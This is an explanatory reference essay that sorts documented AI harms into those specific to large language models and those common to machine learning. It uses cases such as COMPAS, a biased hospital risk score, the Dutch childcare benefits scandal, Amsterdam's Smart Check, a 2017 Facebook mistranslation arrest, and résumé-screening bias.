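# Which documented AI harms are specific to large language models and which are common to machine learning

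## How predictive systems and language models differ, and how to classify their harms

Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI) is machine learning, and several kinds of system cause the harms that people often group together as "AI harms". Predictive systems score or sort people for one fixed purpose, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer almost any request in fluent text. Other models generate images, video or voices. "Generative AI" covers both LLMs and these media generators. A "general-purpose model", such as a large LLM, can do many different tasks and is used in many products.

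Whether a harm is specific to LLMs or common to machine learning affects whether a safeguard designed for credit scores will work on a chatbot, and whether a law written for one kind of system makes sense for the other. Most of the differences between predictive systems and language models start with how developers build them.

### Building a predictive system

The developer of a predictive system starts with a task and a set of past cases whose outcomes are known. Each case has inputs, such as a borrower's income, debts and repayment history, and a label that records the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. In supervised learning, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If training works, the model will then give good answers for new people whose outcomes are still unknown.

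To test a predictive model, the developer keeps some of the labelled cases, called the holdout set, out of training. The finished model scores these cases, and the developer counts how often it was right, how many of the actual loan defaults it caught, and whether it erred more often for one group than for another. Wang and Barocas (2025) observe in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that such a test is unusually straightforward, because the evaluator knows what to measure and what inputs to expect, and a second evaluator with the same data can repeat the result. They also note that predictive models are very sensitive to the exact task. A model that fits its labels perfectly can still fail if the labels represent something slightly different from what its users want to know.

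COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend within two years, shows a typical harm of predictive systems. It uses 137 features of the defendant, but not race. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what later happened to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that COMPAS was right 66 per cent of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly marked 45 per cent of the Black defendants as likely to, compared with 24 per cent of the white defendants. Anyone with the scores and the outcomes could measure this serious harm.

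### Building a large language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It does so one piece at a time, so that the probability of a whole passage is a product:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be part of a word) given all the words before it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to Frederick Jelinek's work on speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s. To turn sound into text, Jelinek's group looked for the text that maximized the product of two probabilities, p(text) × p(sound | text). Only the second involves sound. Because p(text) is just the probability that people would produce that text, it stays the same whether the task is transcription, translation or answering a question.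 An LLM is, roughly, a very large model of p(text).

Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in text from a substantial part of the public internet. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every candidate word, and the developers adjust it to make the word that actually came next more probable. Researchers call this self-supervision because the text itself provides the right answers, so training does not require labels of the kind a credit model needs. To write, the trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process with the longer passage.

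A model in this state continues text but does not reliably do what it is asked, so developers train it further. In instruction training, they show it requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare candidate responses, and the developer uses reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns a reward, to push the LLM towards the kind of response they prefer. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026) lists known problems with this step: the ratings are noisy and sometimes biased, and one reward model can hardly represent people who disagree. Raters reward responses they approve of, so truth counts only as far as they can recognise it.

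These later stages have become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation during use, and less from model size. It also estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so most products use another organisation's model.

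Predictive and generative systems are not always easy to separate. BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained by self-supervision but does not produce flowing text. An employer can ask an LLM to score job applicants, and Wang and Barocas would still call that model generative because it was developed the same way. Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest describe recommendation systems in which older predictive components and generative ones supply inputs to each other. A harm is therefore better classified by which of the system's properties caused it than by whether the system is labelled predictive or generative.

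### Scale, fluency and open-endedness

Three properties set LLMs apart from a typical predictive system, though none belongs to them exclusively.

"Scale" refers to two separate things: the size of a model's training data, and the number of people and products that rely on one model. A developer can list every column in a credit model's training data, but an LLM's training text is too long for anyone to read. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that this text may be too large for people to vet. More data, together with a larger model and more computation, also brings abilities that appear with little warning. Ganguli and colleagues report that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as all three grow, while its performance on particular tasks jumps irregularly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3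 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. In the same researchers' tests, the toxicity of generated text also rose steadily with model size.

The more people rely on one model, the more people a fault in it can affect. LLMs and predictive systems differ only in degree in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts almost a billion users of general-purpose AI. NIST describes the underlying models as possible single points of failure, because a skew in one of them passes into everything built on it. Predictive systems pose the same danger when many banks or employers buy the same score. NIST's term for this danger, "algorithmic monoculture", covers repeated use of any one algorithm in lending or hiring.

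Fluency is the ability to produce well-formed, confident text whether or not it is true. It follows directly from next-word training, which rewards plausible continuations and doesn't separately check the facts. In an early example, Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to say something offensive, and it listed offences by other AI systems, including IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Those systems did have problems, but the assistant got the details wrong and gave misleading answers when the researchers asked whether it was sure.

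People who do not know something tend to hesitate or be vague, which helps others recognize their ignorance. Fluent generated text can be wrong without showing either sign. It may also include invented reasoning or references, which NIST identifies as a further cause of misplaced trust. People also trust predictive scores too much, because they tend to defer excessively to automated systems (automation bias), but a score alone does not include reasons to believe it.

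Open-endedness means having no fixed task and no fixed list of possible inputs or outputs. A credit model takes the fields on a form and returns a score, while an LLM accepts whatever anyone types. When the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, players found prompts that got it to discuss any subject, so a product apparently built for one purpose gave access to the whole model. Ganguli and colleagues write that systems with open-ended inputs and outputs have existed for decades, but that the breadth and capability of recent ones are new.

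The same researchers tested this property using the Broward County records. They wrote a short description of each defendant, using the wording of an earlier experiment on human volunteers, then gave language models a few worked examples and asked whether the person would reoffend. The models were not designed for this task, and the researchers think they should not be used for it. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent for COMPAS. Its false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.5 times the rate for white defendants when the description left out race, and 2.21 times when it mentioned race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The model had lower false positive rates than COMPAS for both groups, so the ratios alone make it look worse than it was. The data contain known measurement errors and the models are old, so the figures don't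 show how an LLM would perform in a court today. The experiment does show that a general text predictor can contain a crude risk score with a bias much like that of COMPAS, and that its developer may not know until someone tests for it.

### Three questions and three classes

Sorting harms by these properties requires asking about each harm three separate things: its cause, its route to the victim, and its remedy.

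Classifying a harm by its cause means asking whether a predictive system would make the same kind of error. Two errors are of the same kind when the same fault in data or design produces them, even if the outputs look different. For example, an image tagger that labels a female doctor "nurse" and an LLM that makes every doctor in its stories a man are making the same kind of error, because both reproduce an association between doctors and men in their training data.

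Classifying a harm by route means asking whether it reaches people through scale, fluency or open-endedness. If a bank turns down a loan because of a bad score, the harm comes through the bank's decision, and the type of model that produced the score makes little difference to the applicant. Harm comes through fluency when someone takes the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot's answer read like a doctor's.

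One way to classify a harm is by whether the usual fixes for predictive systems also work for LLMs. These fixes are correcting the labels or the data, testing on held-back cases with known outcomes, comparing error rates between groups, and having a competent person review the output before anyone acts on it. Some work unchanged for LLMs, but others depend on a list of possible inputs, which an open-ended system does not have.

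| Class | Same kind of error in a predictive system? | Route through scale, fluency or open-endedness? | Predictive fix works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Yes | No | Yes |
| LLM-specific | No | Yes | No |
| Mixed | Any other combination of answers | | |

A harm is generic when its cause, route and remedy are the same as in predictive systems. It is LLM-specific when all three depend on an LLM's scale, fluency or open-endedness, and mixed when it is shared in some respects and new in others. Harms done with generated images, video or voices form a separate category, synthetic-media harm, because they require generative AI but not a language model. This reference's working definitions do not come from a statute or standard, and another author could reasonably define the categories differently.

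The two unmixed verdicts are deliberately hard to reach. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and six of those count as mixed. A verdict of "mixed" therefore conveys very little without the three answers.

Harms should not be classified by cause alone because, according to Weidinger and colleagues, where a risk originates is an imperfect guide to what will reduce it. For example, an LLM can leak private data because the data were in its training text. A developer can clean the text, but can also train the model by methods that limit what any one record contributes, or restrict who may use the model and for what. A familiar fault may also need a new test if it occurs in a system to which the old test cannot be applied.

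The reoffending experiment is an easy case for these questions. Suppose a court had used the language model's predictions. The cause would be shared with predictive systems, because the bias came at least partly from the same sort of records. The route would also be shared, because a judge would receive a yes or a no and the defendant would suffer from the judge's decision. Comparing error rates between groups would expose the bias, as it did for the researchers. The harm would therefore be generic, even though an LLM caused it. The one reservation is that the remedy works only if somebody knows the court is using the model this way, and the developer of an open-ended system may well not know.

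### What earlier lists separate and what they leave together

Researchers and agencies have listed the risks of AI for years but have rarely sorted them by whether LLMs cause them. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) identified a similar gap, noting that no risk-based framework documented which risks were shared across models and contexts and which were specific to particular ones.

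Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, came closest to this early on. They described 21 risks in six areas and gave a mechanism for each. Discrimination and toxicity arise because the model accurately reflects unjust language in its training text. Misinformation arises because the model gives high probability to false statements, and malicious use arises because people set out to do harm. The sixth area, on automation, access and the environment, covers risks that apply to AI systems more broadly, such as energy use and the loss of good jobs.

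The other five areas also include harms that are common to machine learning. The paper describes several of its risks as "neither novel nor exclusive to LMs", and its discussion of discrimination draws heavily on credit scoring, reoffending scores and a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned, none of which are chatbots. The sixth area differs from the others chiefly because its harms are economic or environmental and therefore indirect, but direct harms can also be common to all machine learning.

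NIST's 2024 document lists 12 risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, a phrase that doesn't separate the two categories. The list includes confabulation, NIST's word for confident falsehood, which the agency explains as a natural result of how generative models work. It also includes harmful bias, although NIST acknowledges that bias can become ingrained in automated systems of many kinds. NIST does draw the distinction for one entry, hidden faults in components bought from other suppliers. These are a risk for traditional AI too, but the size of the training data and heavy reuse of a few models make the risk worse for generative AI. The list also covers abusive synthetic imagery, which doesn't require a language model. This broad grouping suits the document's purpose of helping organisations manage whatever generative system they have. Knowing that credit scores are also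 biased is of little use to a company that must deal with bias in its chatbot, at least until the company looks for a fix.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies the risks of language models and other AI systems together. The team extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. To sort them by type of harm, the team started with a 2022 version of the Weidinger taxonomy, which covered language models, and revised it to fit the other risks. The risks that most often did not fit the original taxonomy concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and failures of competition and governance. The revised taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 risks in them.

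A list made for language models could be stretched this far, but that is only weak evidence that the harms overlap, for two reasons. The researchers concede that starting from an existing framework affects how they interpret the material. Much of the material was also already about generative systems. Of the 74 documents, 13 dealt with LLMs, 10 with generative AI, 8 with general-purpose AI and only 3 with machine learning, while 27 never defined what kind of AI they meant. The repository's companion scheme classifies each risk by who or what caused it, whether it was intended, and whether it came before or after release. It does not classify risks by type of model, so a biased risk score and a chatbot's slur can get the same classification.

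These are all mostly lists of risks, meaning things that could happen. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, distinguish risks from harms, which are setbacks people have already suffered, and base their taxonomy on what people report. They used an LLM to select 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and group them into 12 categories. The posts mix experience with worry, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male and American than the public. In a check of the filter, about three in ten of the posts it had accepted did not belong. The method still found problems that the expert lists barely covered, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. The study's definition of AI includes machine learning, automated decisions, LLMs and generated media, which helps catch new harms early but does not help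 identify which kind of system caused them.

### A hard case: the 2017 translation arrest

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted on Facebook a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, with a greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that the bulldozer added to their suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. The police discovered their mistake while questioning him and released him.

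A police spokeswoman confirmed the man's arrest on suspicion of incitement and his release. Facebook admitted the translation error and apologised in a statement that appears in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. There is less evidence that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, a detail that comes from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, lists the case as Incident 72.

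Facebook's mistranslation is hard to classify because the system had features of both predictive systems and language models. It produced the kind of fluent text now associated with LLMs, but it could only translate, not chat, write code or give medical advice. The similarity comes from a shared history. Translation was one of the problems for which engineers developed models of likely sentences, and the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs today, was first proposed for machine translation. Facebook had announced its own move to neural networks for translation only that August, according to IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post*.

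Facebook never explained the cause of the error in public detail, and commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, disagreed about it. The word was a colloquial blessing, something like "may He give them a good morning". One suggestion was that the software had in effect swapped a letter and arrived at "slaughter them". Another was that it had picked a rare dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning", and a third was that it had confused the word with a similar one meaning "hurt". These are guesses, though some of the commenters were evidently knowledgeable. The choice among them may not matter here, because on each account the system misread a word that was probably scarce in its training data. A predictive system built to flag threatening posts could make that error for the same reason, so the cause is common to both kinds of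 system.

The translation system was not an LLM, but its harm came through fluent text, which a threat detector would not have produced. A threat detector would have given the officers a flag or a score, and they would have known that a machine had assessed the post. The translation gave them what looked like the man's own words. "Attack them" is a fluent sentence, and someone who cannot read the original has nothing to suggest that it is a guess.

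The older remedies would have worked here. Translation has a fixed task, so a developer can test the system on held-back sentences with known translations and add colloquial Arabic to the training data if the results are poor there. Scoring is rougher than for a yes-or-no prediction because a sentence has more than one acceptable translation. The most effective and cheapest fix was to have an officer who read Arabic check the translation, which would have prevented the arrest.

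The harm is therefore mixed, with a new route but a cause and remedy common to machine learning. The definition of an LLM-specific harm has to require all three, because if fluency in the route were enough, a single-purpose translator from 2017 would count as the source of one. If the officers had pasted the post into a modern chatbot and got the same wrong translation, the answers about cause, route and remedy would be the same, even though the machine would be an LLM.

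### When no predictive system could do the job

The method's main weakness is the question about cause, which assumes that some predictive system could have been in the same position. Often none could, because risk scores don't draft letters or keep lonely people company. In those cases, the literal answer to the question would always be "no". Any harm from writing or conversation would then be close to counting as LLM-specific simply because older machines could not write or converse, whatever the nature of the harm.

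In such cases the comparison has to be with the closest alternative for doing the same job, whether that is a search engine, a recommender system (software that picks the next video or product to show), or a person. Other methods need a comparison too. NIST notes, in a footnote to its list, that the idea of harm assumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse, and that people may disagree about which baseline is right.

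Whether a harm counts as specific to language models can depend on what the model is compared with. Excessive chatbot use looks entirely new when compared with the harms of credit scoring. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a comparison with video recommenders, which researchers had already found to encourage excessive use. A chatbot tuned to the same measures of success might be expected to share that fault, so the harm looks familiar, though the conversation is still new. The harm looks different again when the chatbot is compared with a talkative friend, who eventually gets tired and leaves. The grief that Rowe and colleagues found among people whose AI companions had disappeared is harder to classify, because comparing it to the closure of an online game seems to understate it and comparing it to a bereavement may overstate it.

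Choosing a baseline always requires judgement. The most defensible one is probably whatever the person would have relied on without the LLM, which may be a search engine for a medical question or a junior colleague for a legal filing. This bases the comparison on the victim's real alternatives rather than the analyst's convenience. If the analyst states the baseline openly, readers who prefer another can redo the reasoning.

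These comparisons also go out of date. In 2024, NIST cited studies in which LLMs gave people trying to make biological weapons minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Specialists call the risk a model adds beyond existing tools its marginal risk. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

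## Hospital and welfare risk scores

Some of the best-documented AI harms do not involve language models. Hospitals, welfare offices and police forces were scoring people years before ChatGPT, so researchers have had time to find out what went wrong and, in a few cases, to test a fix. Harms from chatbots count as new only if they differ from these older ones.

### A hospital score with the wrong target

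Many American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product, which *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies as Optum's ImpactPro. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

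The researchers had the scores, their inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race as an input.

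The fault was in the label, because the developers had trained the model to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest reasons including poor patients' difficulty getting to care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate illness in Black patients.

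The usual holdout test would not have exposed this bias. In the top 5 per cent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the model looked fair when tested against cost, the label it was trained to predict. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

The study gives two estimates of what a correction would do. One comes from a simulation of the group scoring above the 97th percentile. The simulation replaced healthier white patients in that group with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It used illnesses that nobody could have known about at the time of scoring, so it measures the size of the bias better than it predicts the effect of a correction.

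The other estimate is the better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained new models that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. Healthcare Finance News published a reply calling the study's conclusions "misleading", because the cost model was only one of many elements and the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. At this hospital, however, doctors' judgement had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share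 was 19.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. It would have been 26.9 per cent if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a score with the right target can harm many people if it looks for something rare. Suppose a welfare office scores 100,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent are committing fraud. The score catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants. It correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudsters, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest people. The chance that a flagged person has committed fraud is only about one in seven:

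P(fraud | flag) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

Statisticians call the share of people who have the trait in question the base rate. The same score becomes more or less trustworthy as the base rate changes:

| Claimants committing fraud | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

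Overall accuracy is misleading here. In the first row, the score classifies about 95 per cent of claimants correctly, but a rule that never flagged anyone would be right 99 per cent of the time. The office could require a higher score before flagging anyone, which would wrongly flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. Most people would never notice a second look at their file, but a frozen payment can make someone miss their rent.

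An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the same effect in practice. Hundreds of hospitals installed the alarm, sold by the American health software company Epic, before anyone independent had tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the alarm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed how poor the alarm was because they see one alert at a time and cannot judge its accuracy across many patients.

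### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch government used a predictive model to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

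The algorithm produced risk profiles, which influenced whom officials suspected. Officials made the accusations and demanded the money back, often on the basis of incorrect data. Wang and colleagues, who put the number of parents at 30,000, overstate the model's role when they write that it "wrongly accused" them. Dutch law, as the authorities then applied it, allowed them to reclaim a family's whole allowance over a small error, and parents had little means of challenging any of this. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) lists the scandal among cases whose root cause was the lack of appeals and similar protections.

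The totals count families wronged by the whole process and don't show how many the model had selected. If officials had chosen families by lottery, different people would have suffered, perhaps including fewer migrants, but the repayment demands would have been just as ruinous. An unbiased model would therefore have left most of that harm in place.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from the scandal. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. City investigators were finding nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated, and officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

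The city followed most of the available advice on fairness. It chose a model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality and age. It consulted outside experts, tested for bias and told staff not to trust the output too much. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, an employee would check every flag and another would make the final decision. A council that included welfare recipients still objected. It wrote that scoring every application was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent were fraudulent.

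The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version, which show why "biased" needs a definition:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
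| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. When such rates differ between groups, no realistic model can equalise all four measures at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted groups to share the burden of wrongful investigation equally.

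To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants unintentionally grew.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. In November the city stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

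Base rates explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but in practice caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can really only establish discrimination after it has happened, which fits Amsterdam's experience.

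Bias remained after the pilot ended, because the city's caseworkers went back to screening applicants. The city had tested these caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### The case against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* asks whether institutions should use any system that predicts something about a person's future with machine learning and then makes a decision about that person. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and the hospital score. They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer shows that it avoids seven common flaws. Critics now usually have to prove that a system does harm.

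Their most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help a student who is leaving to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets high bail because of a high risk score and the bail makes reoffending more likely. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) address the same gap between prediction and intervention. To close it, a developer would need to know how each possible action affects each kind of person, which records of past cases rarely show.

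Another objection is that individual lives are hard to predict. A model with only two inputs nearly matched COMPAS. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine three defendants with the same age, record and family history. One is remorseful, one is innocent, and one means to offend again, but all three get the same risk score. They also describe an 85-year-old patient who, software predicted, would be ready to leave care after 17 days. Her insurer stopped paying on that basis, although she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help.

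The remaining objections concern wrong targets, unrepresentative training data, unequal errors between groups, people gaming the score, and the cost of appeals. Appeals are a particular difficulty because they need staff, and automation is often meant to save on staff. Wang and colleagues say that design changes cannot easily fix these flaws. The hospital case is evidence against them on one point, because a new label removed most of the measured bias, though nobody showed that the repaired score picked the patients the programme would help most.

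The main reply is that human decisions may be worse. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues on whom to jail before trial. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These gains would be large if they held outside a simulation.

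Narayanan answers that the study does not establish how risky a person must be before jail is justified. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk could justify it, and no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. An algorithm could therefore be better than judges and still not be good enough to justify detention.

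In the hospital, a model with a better label would have done more for Black patients than the doctors did, but in Amsterdam the model was no better than the caseworkers. Amsterdam is also a borderline case for the argument, because Smart Check judged applications that people had already filed and did not predict their futures. The case for a presumption against scoring seems strongest where a wrong score leads to punishment or debt and the person cannot appeal quickly.

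### Recent cases

These older kinds of harm continue, though attention has moved to chatbots. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists new entries in the AI Incident Database, including the arrest of a Tennessee woman in a North Dakota fraud case. She reportedly spent months in jail because of a facial-recognition error. Atherton calls the error "purported", so the details may change.

Facial recognition has a fixed task, scoring how alike two faces are, but it has a base-rate problem when used to search large databases. If police compare a suspect's photograph with 10 million others and the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000, the search will return about 100 innocent people and at most one culprit. Such a match can suggest where to look, but it is weak evidence for an arrest. Earlier research cited by Obermeyer and colleagues also found that these systems are worse at recognising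 women and Black people.

The same roundup includes a sepsis alert, purportedly from an AI system, that nearly led to a dialysis patient receiving possibly inappropriate intravenous fluids. A clinician prevented it.

### Cause, route and remedy

These harms come from labels, training data, thresholds and base rates, and all of these causes can arise in a predictive system. The harms reach people through institutions' decisions. A patient who misses out on a nurse never sees the score and may not know it exists, so the fluency and open-endedness of LLMs play no part. Heavy reliance on one product increases the number of people harmed, but that is not specific to LLMs.

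The remedies are also familiar, but their results were uneven. Changing the label worked in a test by the maker of the hospital risk score. Reweighting the data worked in Amsterdam's tests but failed in use. Human review protected the dialysis patient but barely changed who entered the hospital programme. The Dutch parents needed a fair appeal and a more forgiving law, which changing the model could not have provided.

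The harms are therefore common to machine learning and, as in the reoffending experiment, would remain so if an LLM did the scoring. An LLM trained to rank patients by future cost would rank Black patients too low for the same reason. Teaching it to refuse dangerous requests would not help, because asking which patients will cost the most is an ordinary request for a hospital to make.

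## Hiring: the same discrimination from two kinds of system

Employers have used both predictive systems and LLMs to decide which applicants a recruiter should consider, so the two can be compared directly. Researchers also have a well-tested way to measure hiring discrimination. They send employers applications that are identical except for the name, then count the callbacks, or invitations to the next stage. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, applications with names associated with White Americans received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with names associated with Black Americans. Such results provide a human baseline for judging screening software.

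### Amazon's résumé model

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on the accounts of five people familiar with it. By 2015 the team had found that the software was marking down women who applied for software development and other technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

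The bias came from the résumés Amazon used to train the model, which it had received over ten years, mostly from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). A model trained on such data can treat traits typical of men as signs of a good engineer. It can do this without data on anyone's sex, just as the hospital score could discriminate without data on anyone's race.

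Amazon edited the software to treat the offending terms as neutral, but could not rule out that it would find other substitutes for sex. Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Bias may not have been the only reason, because the version of Dastin's story in Arab News (2018) adds that the tool's results were almost random. The tool was experimental, and nobody has established how many women, if any, missed out on a job because of it.

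### Audits of language models

An employer can paste a job description and an application into an LLM and ask it to evaluate the applicant, without needing ten years of résumés. Researchers test these systems much as they test human recruiters, by changing the name on an application and keeping everything else the same.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. All three were built from the same LLM, Mistral-7B. To rank résumés, the researchers measured how close each résumé's list, v(r), was to the job description's list, v(d):

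similarity = v(r) · v(d)

Both lists are scaled to length 1, so a higher product means a closer match. The researchers added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10 per cent for each job. They tested each model in each occupation, making 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1 per cent of cases and Black names in 8.6 per cent. They favoured men's names in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. They favoured White men's names over Black men's names in every test. These percentages don't measure the size of the gaps.

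The result for race depended heavily on which names the researchers used. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the American population. When the researchers chose equally common names, Black names were favoured in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore have been a preference for familiar names, which would still disadvantage real applicants with unfamiliar ones.

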